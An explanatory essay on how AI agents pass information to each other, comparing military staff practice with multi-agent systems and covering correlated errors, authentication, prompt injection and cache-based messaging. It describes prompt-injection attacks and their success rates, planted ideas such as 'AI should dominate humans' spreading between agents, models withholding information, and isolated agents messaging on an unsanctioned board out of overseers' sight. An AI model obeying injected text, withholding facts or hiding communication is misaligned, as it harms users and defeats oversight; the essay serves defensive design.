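Machines can easily copy a message exactly, send it to a thousand recipients and log every word. They are also more prone than people to some failures. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a language model can't reliably distinguish information in a document from instructions it should follow. Most military practices for passing on information still help AI agents, but some provide weaker evidence than they do between people. For example, a second opinion adds little evidence if it comes from a copy of the first agent.

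### How far does the military comparison go?

In *The Digital Battle Staff*, Marshall (2026), a retired US Army officer, argues that the military is the solution to coordinating AI agents, not just a metaphor for it. He starts with the staff that Napoleon took over in 1796, whose specialised departments let one commander direct an army too large for one person to manage alone. AI companies have since arrived at orchestrators and specialised workers without consulting military doctrine, which he compares to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

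A commander's attention and a context window are both limited, so the two kinds of organisation do resemble each other, but organisations with the same structure can still lose information in different ways. Marshall also misreports some of his evidence, giving 17.2 as the error amplification for decentralized teams. Kim and colleagues reported 17.2 for agents that never communicate and 7.8 for decentralized teams.

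| | Between people | Between AI agents | Does the military lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and broadcasting | Slow, and copies pick up errors | Cheap and exact, but every recipient has to process the text | Yes: send each recipient what it needs |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Usually seconds | It changes: a read-back costs little but proves less |
| Memory between sessions | Patchy but automatic | None, unless software stores it | It changes: files have to replace experience |
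| Motives for withholding | Careers, rivalry, fear of punishment | No career, yet some models withhold | It changes: clear instructions replace career incentives |
| Shared background | Similar training, different experience | Often identical training, separate context windows | Yes: state the purpose and the context |
| Errors | Partly independent | Often the same | It fails when the second opinion comes from a similar model |
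| Proof of identity | Faces, voices, passwords | Digital signatures, which other software has to check | Yes, if the check happens outside the model |
| Record | Incomplete | Potentially complete, for text | It changes: reading the record is the hard part |

### Copying is cheap, but reading is not

If each of *N* agents sends a message of *m* tokens to all the others, together they have to process

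N(N − 1)m tokens.

If every agent sends a 500-token message to every other agent, each round takes 45,000 tokens for ten agents and almost five million for 100. Each of the 100 agents receives 49,500 tokens per round, so four rounds would nearly fill a context window of 200,000 tokens. The volume may distract the agents long before then, as constant updates did in Anthropic's early research system.

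The commander's list of critical facts therefore suits agents too. Copying is easy for machines, so an agent can also attach the original document to a short message.

### A read-back proves less

Machines also exchange messages faster than people do. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a small model took about 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, which a person would need around 25 seconds to say aloud. Developers could therefore require a read-back at every handoff without adding much delay.

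Between people, a read-back mainly catches words that the recipient misheard. Agents rarely have that problem, because software rarely garbles text in transit. More often, a model repeats a fact correctly and then fails to act on it. In Chao and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify an outdated fact when asked, but still accepted it when a request was based on it.

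A back-brief is a better test because it would require the payment agent to explain what the passport's expiry date means for the purchase before it pays. The agent could still explain this correctly and buy the ticket anyway, so a program should hold the payment until the dates pass a check.

Speed also removes pauses in which somebody might notice a mistake. Marshall writes that an army brigade's planning cycle traditionally takes 16 to 26 hours. In a report Marshall cites, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues that this is too slow for future wars and that AI agents could cut it to minutes. That may be right about war, but a slow process also gives staff time to object. Developers can keep some of that benefit by making agents stop before actions they cannot undo.

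### Memory, motives and shared background

A liaison officer is useful because of what they remember about both units. An agent starting a new session remembers only what software has saved, so written handovers matter more for agents than for people. One advantage of forgetting is that a new agent is not used to existing problems. The AWACS controllers over Iraq had become used to helicopters being on the wrong frequency, but a new agent might report the mismatch.

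Text that an agent has saved elsewhere remains after its context window is wiped. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread from agent to agent, including in chains where each agent lost its context between sessions. The ideas survived because agents had copied them into memory files. An agent that relies on such files in place of experience therefore has to check what is in them.

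AI agents have no careers that a leak could damage, so much of what the 9/11 Commission recommended about incentives has no direct equivalent for them. Yet some models, most clearly o3, withheld information even when sharing had no downside for them. Explicitly instructing them to share, which is simpler than reforming an agency, helped but did not fully solve the problem.

Two officers from the same academy can use shorthand with each other, and two copies of one model have even more in common because their training was identical. But the copies' context windows hold different information, and one copy can wrongly assume that the other has the same information about the task. Cognition's Devin made this mistake when it managed other Devins. Including a statement of intent with the task helps for the same reason it does in an army.

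### Copies make the same mistakes

Suppose three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

If they always make the same errors, voting leaves them at 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. In terms of how much the vote varies, *n* agents whose votes have a correlation of γ are worth

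n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten, and no number of agents is worth more than 1/γ.

Errors can be highly correlated across models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Some of the vote's shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal say, but independent errors would not have clustered so heavily on one wrong option.

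Using models from different makers does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same problem in code. The 48 programs it compared did not fail independently, even across different agents and programming languages.

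*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) provides a small counterexample. Three agents listed the hazard codes of chemical substances and voted, and the vote corrected 36 of 37 individual failures. But one model failed on only one of seven substances and another on three, so there was a 4/7 chance that their failures would not overlap by chance alone. The paper calls this weak evidence about correlation.

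People with the same training share errors too. Both F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them, which is partly why the wingman's confirmation was worth so little. The problem is more severe with agents. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that using a different model may not solve it if both models read the same faulty source. Giving the second agent different evidence, such as the traveller's diary instead of the flight agent's summary, is usually better.

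### Who sent the message?

Soldiers identify each other by voice, face or password. Software can use a digital signature, which is much harder to fake. The sender's program combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient's program checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes a single character of the message.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or that nobody misled the agent that wrote it. A missing or wrong code doesn't prove that the sender is hostile, as the Black Hawk crews' use of code 42 showed.

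Software outside the language model performs this check, then usually puts the message into the context window with a label that gives its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds rather than by its label. In one test, text that imitated a trusted source misled frontier models 60% of the time.

Military authentication therefore works between machines only if a program acts on the result. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash accepted a stranger as its owner. A program that checked the sender's user ID before every file deletion would have stopped the stranger.

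### When a document works as an order

The difficulty with labels is part of a larger problem. Data and instructions have the same form in a text channel, so text that an agent is only supposed to read can change what it does. Suppose the flight-search agent opens an airline's web page where someone has hidden a sentence telling AI assistants to book the most expensive fare. The model receives the user's request and that sentence in one stream of text, and may follow either. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

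Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that this solution isn't available for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training can make a model more likely to follow its real instructions, but this may never work as completely as the database fix.

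An army separates orders from other messages in a way that a model doesn't. A leaflet telling soldiers to withdraw isn't an order, because orders arrive by another route and in another form. People do fall for forged orders, but an enemy has to imitate the route as well as the words.

Training agents to ignore any instruction in the material they read would protect them against malicious web pages, but it could also cause information failures, because many useful facts reach an agent as instructions. For example, the calendar agent might tell the payment agent, "Do not pay until the traveller has renewed the passport." A payment agent that ignored this message would buy a ticket the traveller could not use.

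### How often do hidden instructions succeed?

Attacks on the best models succeed in a small and falling share of attempts, but success rates differ greatly between models and tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, across thirteen models from 2025 or earlier. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound because participants could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand. But an attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply concealed it, so the figures leave out cases where an agent obeyed and then mentioned it.

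Anthropic used a later set of attacks from the same organisers in its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's tests but the strongest in OpenAI's own, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in tools and outside content succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna and 3.77% against Sol. Direct attacks in a chat with Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

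Resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. But in Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Adding software that inspects incoming material cut this to four. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) comments that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better.

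All of these tests put the instruction in a document, web page or tool result. Messages between agents have been tested less, and the results are more worrying. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), at least one assistant adopted a planted instruction in 78% to 100% of runs, whichever model the assistants used. The instruction then reached nearly every agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but always missed some with GPT-5.6 Luna.

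These high rates are compatible with the low ones above, because each run includes many encounters. An instruction with a 5% chance of success at each encounter would succeed at least once in 50 independent encounters with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found more resistance. They placed one agent with an idea to spread in a group of six writing software together. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. A short warning in each agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The researchers consider the threat real but currently limited. Some of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

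Since any model can be misled, David C recommends limiting what a misled agent can do. Under one rule he cites, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading web pages would have no access to the credit card. In a pipeline, this rule has to keep applying to the text after every handoff. If the flight-search agent copies a sentence from a web page into its message, the payment agent should trust that sentence no more than it would trust the page. It can do so only if the message records where the sentence came from (its provenance).

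### A record too long to read

After the 1994 shootdown, investigators had to rely on testimony to reconstruct part of what people had known. Software can save every message between agents word for word, and can sometimes rerun the events. In that respect, a failure should be easier to review in a multi-agent system than in an army.

Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Many logs omit what each agent received, and a log covers only the channels its developers know about. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

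### Exchanging internal states

Agents don't have to communicate in words. When a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into lists of numbers. The model keeps two of these lists for later use, the key and the value, and together they make up the key-value cache, or KV cache. A key works like the label on a folder and a value like its contents. To write the next token, a layer compares what it is looking for with every key, turns the matches into weights a₁ to aₙ that add up to 1, and combines the values:

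a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

The cache saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token. It can also serve as a message. If one agent has read a long report, software can join its cache to another agent's, and the second agent continues as if it had read the report itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) does this for agents that run on the same model. A different model generally can't use the cache without conversion.

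Passing a cache instead of a written message appeals to developers because writing a message takes time and the sender has to choose what to include. A cache of the traveller's diary would contain the passport date whether or not the calendar agent would have put it in a message.

### Capacity is not information

By nominal capacity, internal states look vastly superior to words. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most

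log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits.

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much.

These figures are upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the recipient could already predict it with 50% confidence, it carries one bit. Similarly, many of the numbers in a vector depend on one another, and small differences between them may not affect what the recipient does.

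A cache also can't contain more information about a text than the text itself, because the model calculates the cache from the text. A note of 100 tokens holds at most 1,700 bits. A hundred of the vectors above would take up about 6.6 million bits, but a recipient with the same model could work out everything they contain about the note by reading it. A cache can still preserve more of the text than a summary does, and it can save the time needed to write one.

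### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues' Cache-to-Cache system connects two different models. A small trained network converts the sender's cache and blends it with the recipient's, leaving both models unchanged. With three different senders and a very small recipient, Qwen3-0.6B, the method scored an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than text messages on four multiple-choice tests. In one timed comparison, an answer took 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6.

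Much of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the other model's knowledge. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the recipient's average score rose from 37.0% to 48.0%, but the score still reached 46.4% when the sender was a copy of the recipient. Both models had read the same question, so the sender's input contained nothing that the recipient's lacked. Fu and colleagues add that a much weaker sender can mislead a stronger recipient.

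Systems from 2026 remove some of these restrictions. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training and works between models of different sizes, but the models must have caches of the same shape and read the same prompt. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested cases where the receiving model had not seen the source. Its trained connection outperformed text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair, all within the Qwen3 family. XKV, from *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), works between model families. It outperformed text on four of five datasets and was 6.8 times as fast, but it needs a trained translator.

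Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the cache conveys anything specific, which better scores don't prove. The sender sees four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The recipient sees only one of the words and has to say which name goes with it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers then replaced the sender's cache with others. The table shows the results for LatentMAS, a system in which all agents run on the same model.

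| What the recipient got | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's cache | 100% | 85.1% |
| A cache made from a list without the answer | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| A cache from a different question | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| A cache of zeros | 1.8% | 0% |
| The list itself, as text | 100% | 99.9% |

A cache can transmit exact facts. When the Qwen model was given a cache from a different question, it did worse than guessing because it usually gave the answer that fitted the wrong list. For Mistral-Nemo, the cache lost some information that plain text preserved, though Cheng and colleagues included the text only to check that the task was solvable, not as a fair comparison.

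The results changed on standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, where the recipient could work out the answer alone. For the Qwen models, swapping in another question's cache changed the score by less than the 2.8 points that LatentMAS's developers had claimed as its gain over text. The recipient needed a cache that looked normal, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. On the medical questions, a cache of zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

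Cheng and colleagues also ran the list test on Cache-to-Cache and detected no transfer of specific facts. The test is harsh for this system, which was designed for two models that read the same input. Still, the result means developers can't assume that such a system will pass a passport date to an agent that has never seen the diary.

Exchanging caches has drawbacks even when it works. The two models must be compatible or have a converter, so the method is a poor fit for agents from competing companies. Neither people nor filters that search text for private details or hidden instructions can read the message. Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because they contain no explicit text. But the list test shows that a recipient with the same model can extract exact facts, so a cache of the traveller's diary could reveal the hospital appointment. *When Latent Agents Lie*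 (2026) raises the question of what happens when a dishonest agent supplies the cache.

Developers can still have the sender write out in plain text any fact that a payment or other serious action depends on. That would restore part of the record, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the recipient had acted on the text or on something else in the cache.
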